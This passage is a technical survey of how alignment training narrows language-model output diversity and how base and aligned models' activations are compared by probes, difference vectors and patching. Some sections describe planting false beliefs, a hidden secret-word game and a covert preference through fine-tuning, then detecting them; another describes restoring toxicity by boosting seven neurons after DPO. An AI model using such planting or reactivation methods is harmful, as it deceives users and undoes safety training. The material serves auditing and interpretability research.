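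The 15 tasks included summarising, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. The researchers measured lexical diversity with EAD, the length-adjusted share of distinct n-grams. For semantic diversity, they turned each of the $K=16$ answers to a prompt into a sentence embedding $e_i$ and computed the average distance between pairs:

$$D=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j).$$

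A value of 0 means all the embeddings point in the same direction. The third measure, the Vendi Score, uses the same embeddings to estimate the effective number of different answers. Suppose the 16 answers form two groups of eight, where the answers within each group are identical and the two groups have nothing in common. The Vendi Score is then 2. The average distance is 0.53, because 64 of the 120 pairs have one answer from each group. Because both measures use the same embeddings, agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

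The fourth measure uses a classifier to predict whether the sentences of one answer follow from those of another or contradict them. A score near 0 means the answers imply each other, a score of 1 means they are logically unrelated, and a higher score means they tend to conflict.

### The loss at each stage

Averaged over the 15 tasks, embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The effective number of answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The table shows the diversity left after each training stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

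| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, almost all of the loss of diversity came with SFT. In the Instruct line, DPO also removed a large share. A later stage's percentage looks small partly because less diversity is left to remove, but the two lines still differ after accounting for this. DPO removed roughly a tenth of the diversity remaining after SFT in the Think model and more than a third in the Instruct model.

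The averages hide changes in opposite directions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the Instruct line lost 39 per cent of the base model's diversity in SFT, regained 21 per cent in DPO and lost another 37 per cent in reinforcement learning. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the same line lost only 8 per cent in SFT and 48 per cent in DPO.

The logical measure fell less than embedding distance on most tasks. For stories, it was 1.16 in the base model, 1.12 in the final Think model and 1.02 in the final Instruct model. The plots may therefore still differ in their details. But the classifier was built for single sentences, and the researchers paired sentences by their position in the text, so two stories with the same plot could easily seem unrelated.

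A separate set of checkpoints gives a similar order. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, sampled ten answers per prompt from the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR versions of OLMo 2 7B. They measured diversity without embeddings. A fixed base model, Qwen2.5-3B, receives the answers one after another, and if they resemble each other, the earlier ones make the last one easier to predict. With $a_n$ for the number of bits per byte needed to predict the last answer, the score is

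$$D=C\times a_n,$$

where $C$ is lower when the individual answers are implausible. Without $C$, random noise would get the highest score. On 150 prompts from a set of ordinary user requests, the score went from 0.481 in the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. As shares of the base score, these are losses of 32, 9 and 1 per cent.

Variety also dropped at each of the three stages (SFT, DPO and RLVR) on a second set of 39 prompts. One published p-value for the step from SFT to DPO is 1.0, which would mean no evidence of a drop. This is probably a misprint, because the effect size beside it implies a tiny p-value. A more serious problem is that every model except the base model received its prompts in a chat template. Templates alone can reduce variety, so part of the 32 per cent drop may not come from SFT.

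### Method or data

Karouzos and colleagues argue that the data matter as much as the method. Their best evidence is from the Instruct line, where SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT rather than from the base model. That Think model had only 38 per cent of the base model's diversity, and Instruct's SFT raised the figure to 62 per cent. The same training method therefore reduced diversity in the Think model and increased it in the Instruct model.

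The researchers point to the origin of the examples. Two related reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the Think examples, while the Instruct examples came from several sources, including three generations of GPT models. The researchers attribute the difference in DPO to the state of the model when that stage began. DPO learns from differences between preferred and rejected answers, so if a model already writes nearly the same answer every time, few alternatives are left to make less likely.

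Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison changes too many things at once to establish either. Nobody trained two Olmo models that differed only in the number of teachers. The Instruct data also leave out the written reasoning and add examples of calling software functions, and retraining a model that has already narrowed may differ from training a base model. In the paper's abstract, the researchers write that data composition determines the collapse, but elsewhere they write more cautiously that the two vary together.

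Springer and colleagues ran a controlled experiment of this kind on a smaller scale. They drew sets of about 200,000 short stories from SimpleStories, the machine-written collection, limited each set to 5, 14 or 48 topics, and fine-tuned the same 2.5-billion-parameter model on each. Models trained on fewer topics wrote stories about fewer topics. The same thing happened when they restricted the narrator's persona instead. Since the method and the number of examples were fixed, these results show that SFT on narrower examples can narrow a model's output. How much of the difference between Olmo's two lines this explains is still unknown.

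Another possible cause is the format of the answers, since Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Karouzos and colleagues removed this reasoning before measuring diversity, but it might still have made the answers more similar. To test this, they started each reply with an empty reasoning block, which made the models answer directly. They concluded that this did not restore diversity on any task.

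The paper's figures contradict this for summaries. With the reasoning suppressed, the final Think model's embedding distance on Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On one set of news articles it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model. The summaries also got much worse. An AI judge preferred the model's news summaries to the reference summaries 98 per cent of the time with reasoning and 50 per cent without it. Some of the recovered variety therefore probably comes from bad summarising. On tasks other than summarisation, suppressing the reasoning changed diversity little or reduced it, so the paper's conclusion holds for most of the tasks tested.

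The RL-Zero result is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless to diversity, because most of these models had not changed much in other ways. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for the final Think model. The AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time. The type of reward also made some difference. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99 per cent of the base model's diversity on average, and one rewarded for working code kept 88 per cent.

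### More varied wording, less varied meaning

In the Olmo 3 study, lexical diversity often rose while semantic diversity fell. On WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas from Reddit, lexical diversity (measured by EAD) rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while semantic diversity (measured by embedding distance) fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that aligned models use varied vocabulary to express the same content.

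This is possible because the measures respond to different things. Take these two invented openings:

*Elias had kept the lighthouse for forty years when the letter came.*

*Nobody wrote to the old keeper on the rock, until one morning somebody did.*

These openings share no bigram, so n-gram measures score them as completely different. A reader would recognise the same story, and a good sentence embedding would place them close together. Sixteen such openings could have a high EAD and a very low embedding distance.

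However, the base model's score of 0.23 is suspiciously low for stories that differ so much in meaning. The five scores that EAD averages, for n from one to five, must add up to about 1.17. Longer n-grams repeat less often, so the 5-gram score is at least as high as the 4-gram score, and the 4-gram score can be at most half the total, or about 0.59. So at least 40% of the 4-grams in the base model's stories must be repeats. Stories with an average embedding distance of 0.54 are unlikely to share that much text. Most of the repetition is probably within single stories, where the base model kept repeating the same text.

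Low temperatures encourage such loops. In the follow-up on text-davinci-003, three of davinci's ten continuations of one story at a temperature of 0.3 ended in endless repetition. Karouzos and colleagues did not measure looping, but they ran the base model both at 0.6 and at its recommended settings (a temperature of 1.0 and a nucleus threshold of 0.7), which allows a partial test. If looping lowered the base model's EAD at 0.6, the score should be higher at the higher temperature.

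| Task | Base EAD at 0.6 | Base EAD at 1.0 | Final Think EAD at 0.6 | Share of the gap that closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.234 | 0.357 | 0.80 | 22% |
| Contested values (PRISM) | 0.237 | 0.376 | 0.74 | 28% |
| Real user requests (WildBench) | 0.300 | 0.475 | 0.71 | 43% |
| Average of 15 tasks | 0.425 | 0.509 | 0.58 | about 55% |

The last column and the Think average are calculated from the published scores. The choice of temperature accounts for more than half of the average rise in lexical diversity, but only about a fifth of the rise on stories.

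The test could overstate or understate the effect of looping. A higher temperature adds ordinary variety as well as preventing loops, so not all of the increase is due to looping. But a nucleus threshold of 0.7 is restrictive, and it made Llama 2's base models repetitive in *Predicting vs. Acting*, so some loops probably remained even at temperature 1.0. Counting repeated n-grams within each story would settle how much of the effect is due to looping.

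EAD does not always rise, either. It was lower in the final Think model than in the base model on five of the 15 tasks, including GSM8K and both sets of programming problems. When the base model runs at its recommended settings, the aligned model has clearly higher EAD on only eight tasks. In the OLMo 2 study, Khoriaty and colleagues report that both EAD and embedding distance showed the loss of diversity. That study used a temperature of 1.0 with no nucleus threshold and stopped answers after 100 tokens, which left little room for loops.

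The fall in semantic diversity is much less sensitive to these choices. At the recommended settings, the base model's embedding distance on stories was 0.588 instead of 0.540, which makes the fall to 0.20 slightly larger. The aligned model's stories vary in wording, with an EAD of 0.80, but are much closer together in meaning than the base model's. The figures don't show that alignment training generally makes a model's wording more varied, since much of the apparent gain may come from the model no longer getting stuck in repetition.

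### Removing bad answers and merging good ones

A model can lose semantic diversity without losing anything useful. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that most of the drop has two harmless causes: alignment training removes irrelevant or unhelpful answers, and it combines the content of several short answers into one long answer. They distinguish distributional pluralism, in which separate answers express different views, from Overton pluralism, in which a single answer covers the range of reasonable views.

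One study compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, with five answers to each. On the controversial questions, the average answer grew from 37 words in the base model to 412 in the chat model. The vocabulary overlap between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36, where 1 would mean identical sets of words. GPT-4 rated the base model's answers 2.21 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, and the chat model's 4.78. It also classified most of the base model's answers as a "yes" or a "no", and most of the chat model's as presenting both sides.

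To find out what information the chat model had lost, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how much of a base model's answer was covered by the chat model's answer to the same open-ended question. The base answers with the most information missing from the chat answer also tended to have low helpfulness ratings. Helpful base answers mostly contained information that the chat model had also given.

They then tested whether the base model could still write like the chat model. They gave it three example questions with chat-style answers, plus a short summary of the chat model's answer to the new question. On the open-ended questions, the closest of five attempts had a word overlap of 0.33 with the chat answer, compared with an average of 0.34 between two chat answers to the same question. This shows that the base model can write chat-style answers, but not that it often does, because the prompt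 included a summary of the chat answer and only the closest attempt counted.

The argument is convincing for only some questions. One of the controversial questions is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and an answer that presents both sides is not obviously more informative than "no". text-davinci-002's noncommittal answer about whether bugs are real would also count as covering both sides. A judge who prefers long, balanced answers will rate a blunt one as unhelpful even if it expresses a view that the chat model never gives. The experiments were also limited to models with at most 7 billion parameters and a sampling temperature of 0.5.

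Later evidence suggests that merged answers leave out many viewpoints. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2026) measured how much of the range of viewpoints a model's answers cover, using 60 questions and a representative sample of 1,208 people in the United States. Eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1.0 would be full coverage. Merging hardly explains narrower output in fiction, because one story can't stand in for several different stories the way one long answer can list several opinions.

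Tasks with checkable answers allow a direct test of the other half of the argument, that alignment training removes bad answers. Karouzos and colleagues compared the variety of all answers with the variety of correct ones on six tasks, including the HumanEval programming problems discussed earlier. If alignment training only removed mistakes, the correct answers would stay as varied as before. The last column, calculated from their published distances, shows the drop in variety among correct answers relative to the drop among all answers.

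| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
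| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On five of the six tasks, most of the narrowing remains when incorrect answers are excluded. HumanEval is the exception, and its result is also the least reliable. One table lists the base model's accuracy on HumanEval as 1.6 per cent, and another lists it as 18 per cent. If the lower figure is right, the estimate for correct base answers depends on about 40 programs. The paper's text also gives percentages that differ from those in the last column, most notably 38 per cent for MBPP, without a formula that would explain the difference.

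The test could understate the real narrowing in one way and overstate it in another. The problems a base model gets right are mostly easy ones, which may have fewer different solutions. That would make its correct answers look less varied and the narrowing look smaller. On IFEval, an answer only has to obey a rule about its form to count as correct, so a rambling base answer can pass. The 91 per cent may therefore still include some removal of bad answers.

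Measuring diversity only over all answers can also hide narrowing. One of the RL-Zero models, trained for longer on code, raised first-attempt success on HumanEval to 66.5 per cent. Its correct programs were nearly alike, with an embedding distance of only 0.071, but its failures still varied, and the distance over all answers was 0.439, slightly above the base model's.

The remaining narrowing makes repeated sampling less useful. A common way to get better answers is to sample many and take the most frequent one, which helps only if the answers differ. On GSM8K, a vote among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 per cent. The final Think model was still far more accurate, but voting raised its accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, to 93.4 per cent.

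### Larger models

In the eight pairs of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models that Springer and colleagues studied, the gap in story variety between base and aligned models grew with model size. To measure variety, the researchers had a language model label each story with a single word for each of eight attributes, such as its location, genre and main character's name. They then computed the entropy of the labels and averaged it over the attributes. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger aligned models wrote less varied stories than smaller ones. Springer and colleagues credit NoveltyBench, a 2025 benchmark, with the first report of this pattern.

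The aligned models remained much less diverse than their base models even with different prompts. The researchers asked the aligned models to brainstorm ideas first, or to write several different stories in one reply. The second method helped most, and with it the diversity of the Llama models stayed roughly constant as model size increased, instead of falling.

Springer and colleagues think that larger models narrow more because they fit the alignment training data more closely, including its limited range of subjects. Two results from models they trained support this. Models that assigned a higher likelihood to held-out SFT examples wrote less varied stories, and training on more examples reduced variety further. The effect of size is less clear in these models, which are all small. SFT reduced story entropy by 1.38 in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 1.83 in the one with 1 billion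 and 1.68 in the one with 2.5 billion. In the released pairs, larger models may also have had somewhat different alignment training from smaller ones, which would affect the trend.

They also tried to prevent this loss of variety. During pretraining, they put short tags before each passage, such as "LOCATION: Baghdad", so that the model learned to generate a tag and then matching text. During SFT, they trained the model on the answers but not on the tags, which left its choice of subjects mostly as it was after pretraining. For the 2.5-billion-parameter model, story entropy was 8.56 in the ordinary base model, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with the tags. The tags thus recovered about 85 per cent of the lost entropy, and scores on standard benchmarks were similar. When the tagged model wrote stories without generating tags first, entropy fell to 7.01. SFT can therefore teach a model to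 follow instructions while preserving most of its variety in subject matter, at least in small models whose pretraining data include the tags.

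## Comparing activations before and after alignment training

To find where in the network a change in output arises, researchers run the base and aligned models on the same text and compare their activations layer by layer. They use cosine similarity, difference vectors and linear probes to describe how the activations differ. Activation patching copies activations from one model into the other to test whether a difference affects the output.

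### What makes two models comparable

Two vectors can have the same number of entries and still not be comparable. Two models of the same design trained from different random starting points might both represent "river", but one mainly in the first entry of its residual stream and the other mainly in the third. Subtracting one vector from the other would then give a large but meaningless difference.

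An aligned model largely avoids this problem because training starts from the base model's weights and changes them only a little. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared released base and aligned models and found a cosine similarity above 0.99 between matching blocks of weights in all eight configurations. Relative to the size of the weights, the change was 0.006 for Mistral v0.3 and 0.11 to 0.16 for the Llama 3.2 models.

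As with next-token probabilities, researchers must give both models the same tokens, using a chat template for both or neither, and compare activations at the same positions.

Who wrote the text also matters. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that the aligned Llama 3.1 70B predicted more confidently when reading its own answers than when reading other models' answers to the same questions, while the base model showed almost no difference. They then grouped activations by how surprising the latest token was or how uncertain the next prediction was, and averaged each group. The averages varied along nearly perpendicular directions in the base model reading web text and the aligned model reading its own replies.

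Replacing the aligned model's replies with another model's produced almost as large a mismatch within the aligned model alone, so the mismatch may not reflect a large effect of training. A comparison on web text can therefore miss changes that appear only when the aligned model reads its own writing. Comparing the models on the aligned model's own answers would show these changes, but those answers are unfamiliar text for the base model.

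### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way. It is 1 if they do, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) averages it over $N$ texts at each layer $\ell$. With $b_i$ for the base model's activation on text $i$ and $a_i$ for the aligned model's, the formula is

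$$\cos(\ell)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{b_i\cdot a_i}{\|b_i\|\,\|a_i\|}.$$

The result is one number per layer. In the toy model with three numbers per vector, the base model's activation for "river" at layer 1 was (1.5, 0.0, 1.0). If the aligned model's activation is (1.5, 0.5, 1.0), the cosine similarity is 0.96.

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared activations in the base and supervised fine-tuned (SFT) versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The similarity between the two versions' activations declined gradually through the network and dropped sharply in the last few layers. They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether texts that have similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. Rotating all of a model's activations together doesn't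 change its CKA score. For OLMo 2 32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 until about layer 56 of 64 and fell to about 0.94 at the end.

The distance between the two models' mean activations also jumped near the end of the network, from less than 1 to more than 12. Part of this jump occurred because activations in both models get much larger in the final layers. Cosine similarity does not depend on the size of the activations, so its drop is better evidence that the late layers changed most.

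Cosine similarity misses changes in length. It would still be exactly 1 if the aligned model doubled every entry for "river". A large entry shared by both vectors can also hide changes. If both toy vectors had a fourth entry of 10, the same change of 0.5 would lower the similarity only to 0.999. Real activations often have a few very large entries, so a similarity near 1 is weak evidence that nothing important has changed. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for example, the similarity of raw activations stayed above 0.96 throughout SFT, but the similarity of the sparse features computed from them fell as low as 0.557.

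Cosine similarity also does not show which changes matter. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured how much fine-tuning changed each layer's attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens it draws information from. They then estimated how much each connection in the fine-tuned network contributed to the task. The 400 most important connections were enough to preserve at least 90 per cent of performance, but the layers containing them were mostly not the ones that had changed most. The study tested narrow tasks rather than general alignment training, and attention patterns are only one kind of change. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a behaviour is located where similarity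 drops.

Zhao and colleagues tried to test directly how much different layers matter by swapping groups of them between the base and SFT models. In OLMo 2 13B, replacing the first or last fifth of the base model's layers lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test by 0.001 or 0.002, while replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. Zhao and colleagues see a consistent pattern across models and tasks, but differences this small could easily be noise.

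### The difference vector

A cosine similarity of 0.96 gives no hint of what changed. Subtracting the two activations for "river" gives (0.0, 0.5, 0.0), which keeps the direction of the change. Averaging such differences over many texts cancels much of what is specific to each text and leaves what training added everywhere. At token position $j$, the average is

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_{i,j}-b_{i,j}\right).$$

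Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used this method to find out what 33 models had each learned from training on a narrow subject. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for instance about baking cakes. Six had trained on bad advice, such as risky investment tips, and six on a game in which they hid a secret word. The last had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. In most of the experiments, this training started from an aligned chat model, so $b$ refers to that model rather than a base model.

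The researchers ran each pair of models on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the differences at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. The result is a vector of up to several thousand numbers that nobody can read directly. They interpreted it in two ways:

- They inserted the vector into a prompt that leads the model to repeat whatever token it has just received, and recorded which tokens the model then found most likely. This method is called Patchscope.
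- They added a multiple of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests, which is called steering.

Between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens related to the training subject, depending on the model and the type of training. When researchers steered the cat-loving model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

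The researchers tested whether these clues were informative by giving them to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained on. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad subject, and higher grades required details.

| Information given to the agent | Prompts it could send to the models | Graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or higher |
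|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-vector results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Difference-vector results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The trace was also readable when they subtracted the base model's activations instead of the chat model's. On ten combinations of model and false fact, the agent did about equally well with either comparison. The narrow training was therefore still detectable when the difference also included all the changes from ordinary alignment training.

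The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by leaning towards cakes at every token, whatever the text. They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned activation $a$ that lay along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part of the earlier model's activation $b$:

$$\tilde a=a-\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}(a-b).$$

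This made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the constant lean was a form of overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse on web text, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions worsened its predictions about as much.

Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the trace. It was much fainter with 4,000 web texts for every 40,000 fine-tuning documents, and with equal numbers the agents no longer reliably found even the broad subject. The trace may have weakened partly because the models learned less. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text reduced the trace to the baseline, but the model had also learned the false facts less well.

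This is also why difference vectors reveal less about ordinary alignment training, which covers thousands of subjects. Suppose that training moves an entry by +0.5 on requests for advice and by −0.5 on requests for stories. If the two are equally common, the average difference is zero, although every activation has changed. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace after broad chat training, but they looked at the start of random web pages. An average over assistant replies could still show something the replies share, such as a direction linked to assistant style.

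### Projection onto a linear probe

When researchers already know which property interests them, they can measure it with a linear probe. They fit its weights $w$ to separate texts with and without the property, and the score of any new activation $h$ is then

$$s=h\cdot w.$$

With $w$ = (0, 1, 0), "river" scores 0.0 in the toy base model and 0.5 in the aligned one. A probe reduces each activation to one number, so researchers can compare the spread of scores across many texts in the two models.

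In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) did this for political partisanship in Llama 3.1 8B. The training data were 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18 of the aligned model, the probe scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one 93.5 per cent of the time. Tam then gave the base and aligned models 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", and projected their layer-18 activations onto the probe's direction.

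| | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The standard deviation measures the compression better than the range, which depends on just two prompts. The base model's highest score came from "The Heritage Foundation promotes...", about a conservative think tank, and its lowest from "The ACLU fights for...", about a civil liberties group. The base model continued both prompts in the organisation's own voice, whereas the aligned model introduced each organisation and listed its positions. Similarly, the base model wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people", while the aligned model described the proposal.

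Tam concludes that alignment training leaves the partisan direction in place and compresses the scores along it. The probe's accuracy on tweets shows that the aligned model still represents partisanship. The comparison with the base model is less certain because Tam trained the probe only on the aligned model and, as Tam points out, the base model's scores may not measure partisanship at all. The positions of the two organisations suggest that the direction means something similar in both models, but confirming this would require a second probe trained on the base model.

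The compression may not be specific to politics either. The aligned model used only 244 different sparse features across the 84 prompts, compared with 706 in the base model, so its activations may have become more alike in general. The prompt format could also contribute. If Tam wrapped the aligned model's prompts in a chat template, the last token before the reply would have been the same for every prompt, while the base model's prompts ended in different words. Projecting both sets of activations onto random directions would show how much of the compression is unrelated to partisanship.

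Alignment training seems to weaken the connection between the partisan direction and the text, at least for the features and strengths that Tam tested. Tam makes the stronger claim that training severs this connection. When Tam steered with the directions of single political features, the base model wrote partisan text and the aligned model stayed balanced. But "severs" is too strong, because in Tam's own earlier work, steering the aligned model along the whole partisan direction reversed its stance on some questions.

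Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, avoided the problem of the single probe by fitting directions separately in the base and aligned models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the directions that separated true from false statements were very similar in the two models. When classifying the aligned model's activations, the base model's probe and the aligned model's own probe differed in accuracy by less than 4 percentage points on six sets of statements.

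The base model's direction for refusing requests did not carry over to the aligned model. Adding the aligned model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8 per cent. Whether a direction carries over through alignment training therefore depends on the property, and a direction found in one model may not have the same effect in the other.

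Repeating the comparison after each training stage can show when a direction changed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted a probe direction in each of several successive versions of Olmo. The directions after SFT, DPO and the full "Think" training were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998. The base model's direction was less similar to these, at 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model, so nearly all of the change happened during SFT. Even at 0.72, the directions are clearly related, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to zero.

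### Activation patching

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To test whether an activation affects the output, researchers run one model, replace its activation at a chosen layer and position with the other model's, and run the rest of the network. If the output moves towards the other model's, the copied activation contains something that affects that output.

An EleutherAI blog post from 2023 provided an early template. It described using reinforcement learning to make a version of GPT-2 small that wrote film reviews produce negative ones. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. After the prompt "This movie was really", the logit for "bad" minus the logit for "good" was −0.09 before this training and 2.02 after it, so "bad" went from slightly less likely than "good" to about 7.5 times as likely.

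The post then copied the trained model's activations into the original model, one location at a time. With $d$ for the logit difference, the effect of each patch was

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{original}}}{d_{\text{trained}}-d_{\text{original}}}.$$

A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it reproduced the whole change. For example, a patch that raised the difference to 0.96 would score 0.5. Only one patch to the residual stream made the original model more negative. It was applied at the last token of the prompt, at the input to the final layer. Attention heads move information between tokens, and patching just two of them in the second-to-last layer made the model prefer "bad".

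The experiment's design partly determined the location, because the training software changed only the last two layers. The post also tested only one prompt and one pair of words. It is a useful demonstration of the method, but it cannot show where ordinary alignment training has its effects.

### Is the effect in the middle layers?

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, applied patching to the released base and aligned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, which have 16 layers. The test material was 80 pairs of answers in which people had marked one as better. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, Chaudhury measured

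$$\Delta\log p=\log p(y^+\mid x)-\log p(y^-\mid x).$$

Copying the aligned model's activations into the base model raised this margin most around layer 8 and had little effect in early and late layers. At layer 9, patching in only the four main components of the aligned activations had about the same effect as patching in the full activations. Chaudhury concludes that preference training works through a small set of directions in the middle of the network.

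The weak effect in the late layers is hard to explain. The final residual stream determines the next-token probabilities, so copying all of it after the last layer should make the base model predict almost exactly what the aligned model predicts. The effect there should be close to the full gap between the two models. If it is small, either the intact models barely differ on these pairs, or Chaudhury copied something other than the full residual stream. In the first case, the peak at layer 8 might come from joining the first half of one model to the second half of another, rather than from anything alignment training does in the intact model.

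The published average effect at layer 9, 160.3, is also suspiciously large. In natural logarithms, the patch would have multiplied the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's by more than $10^{69}$. Differences in length could produce such a number, because the formula adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer. If a patch disrupted the model and lowered the log-probability of every token by 4, an answer 40 tokens shorter than the other would gain 160 relative to it, whatever it contained. This would also explain why four components did as well as the full activations. Chaudhury included controls with random activations and with a model's own activations, but dividing by answer length would check for this more directly.

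The statistics give the argument little support. Chaudhury used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to predict the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 had a non-zero coefficient, −0.18, so a larger distance there went with a smaller gain, the opposite of what would support the argument. Distances at neighbouring layers also tend to rise and fall together because each layer adds to the same residual stream. In that situation, LASSO often keeps one layer and drops its neighbours, even if they matter about as much.

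A careful experiment on one small model could show that localised effects are possible, but not that alignment is localised in general. Chaudhury acknowledges that the results may differ for other models and data. Llama 3.2 is also unusual in that its weights changed more than those of most other families in the eight-configuration comparison. It is unclear which training stage is responsible for the effects, because the study describes the aligned model as the product of SFT in one place and labels it DPO in another. At most, the study suggests that the middle layers of this model are a good place to look next.

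Patching results are clearer for narrower behaviours. Du and colleagues copied activations between base and aligned models while the models judged whether simple statements, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", were true. Copying from the base model into the aligned one almost always transferred the judgement, but copying in the other direction often failed. They infer that the aligned model can still use the base model's representations of facts, and that training has added new ones that the base model cannot use. Chaudhury's main experiment used the less reliable direction, from aligned to base, though for a different behaviour.

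*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared individual attention heads in a base model and an aligned one, using the same question phrasing for both. The heads that retrieve an answer had similar effects in both models. Among the early heads, which carry an opinion stated in the prompt, the ten strongest had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the aligned one. Alignment training seems to have strengthened components that were already in the base model.

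### DPO and toxicity in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied all of these ideas in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, an influential early study of what DPO does inside a model. They used DPO to train GPT-2 medium to write less toxic text, with pairs of toxic and harmless continuations as training data. They first fitted a linear probe for toxicity and searched the network's weights for vectors that pointed in the same direction as the probe.

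They searched in the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes every token separately. It consists of thousands of neurons, and each neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. For a residual stream $x$, the MLP adds

$$\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=\sigma(k_i\cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that is close to zero for most negative inputs. A neuron therefore adds much of its value vector only when $x$ points in roughly the same direction as its key. Some of the value vectors that Lee and colleagues found made swear words and insults more likely.

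DPO lowered the average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors remained in the model and, like every other set of weights, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their values before DPO. But many tiny weight changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream. The shifted activations matched the toxic neurons' keys less closely, so those neurons fired less.

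Lee and colleagues then reversed the effect by making the keys of seven toxic neurons ten times as large, so that the neurons responded strongly again. The toxicity score rose back to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text no worse than before. This shows that DPO had left the toxic vectors usable. It doesn't show that quieting these neurons was a large part of what DPO did, because a tenfold boost can bring back toxic text even if it was only a small part.

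Later the same year, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that quieting toxic neurons was indeed only a small part of how DPO reduces toxicity. They trained four models with DPO, then took each original model and set only its 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after training. This patch reproduced 24 per cent of the drop in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 17 per cent in Mistral 7B, 3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 2 per cent in Gemma 2 2B.

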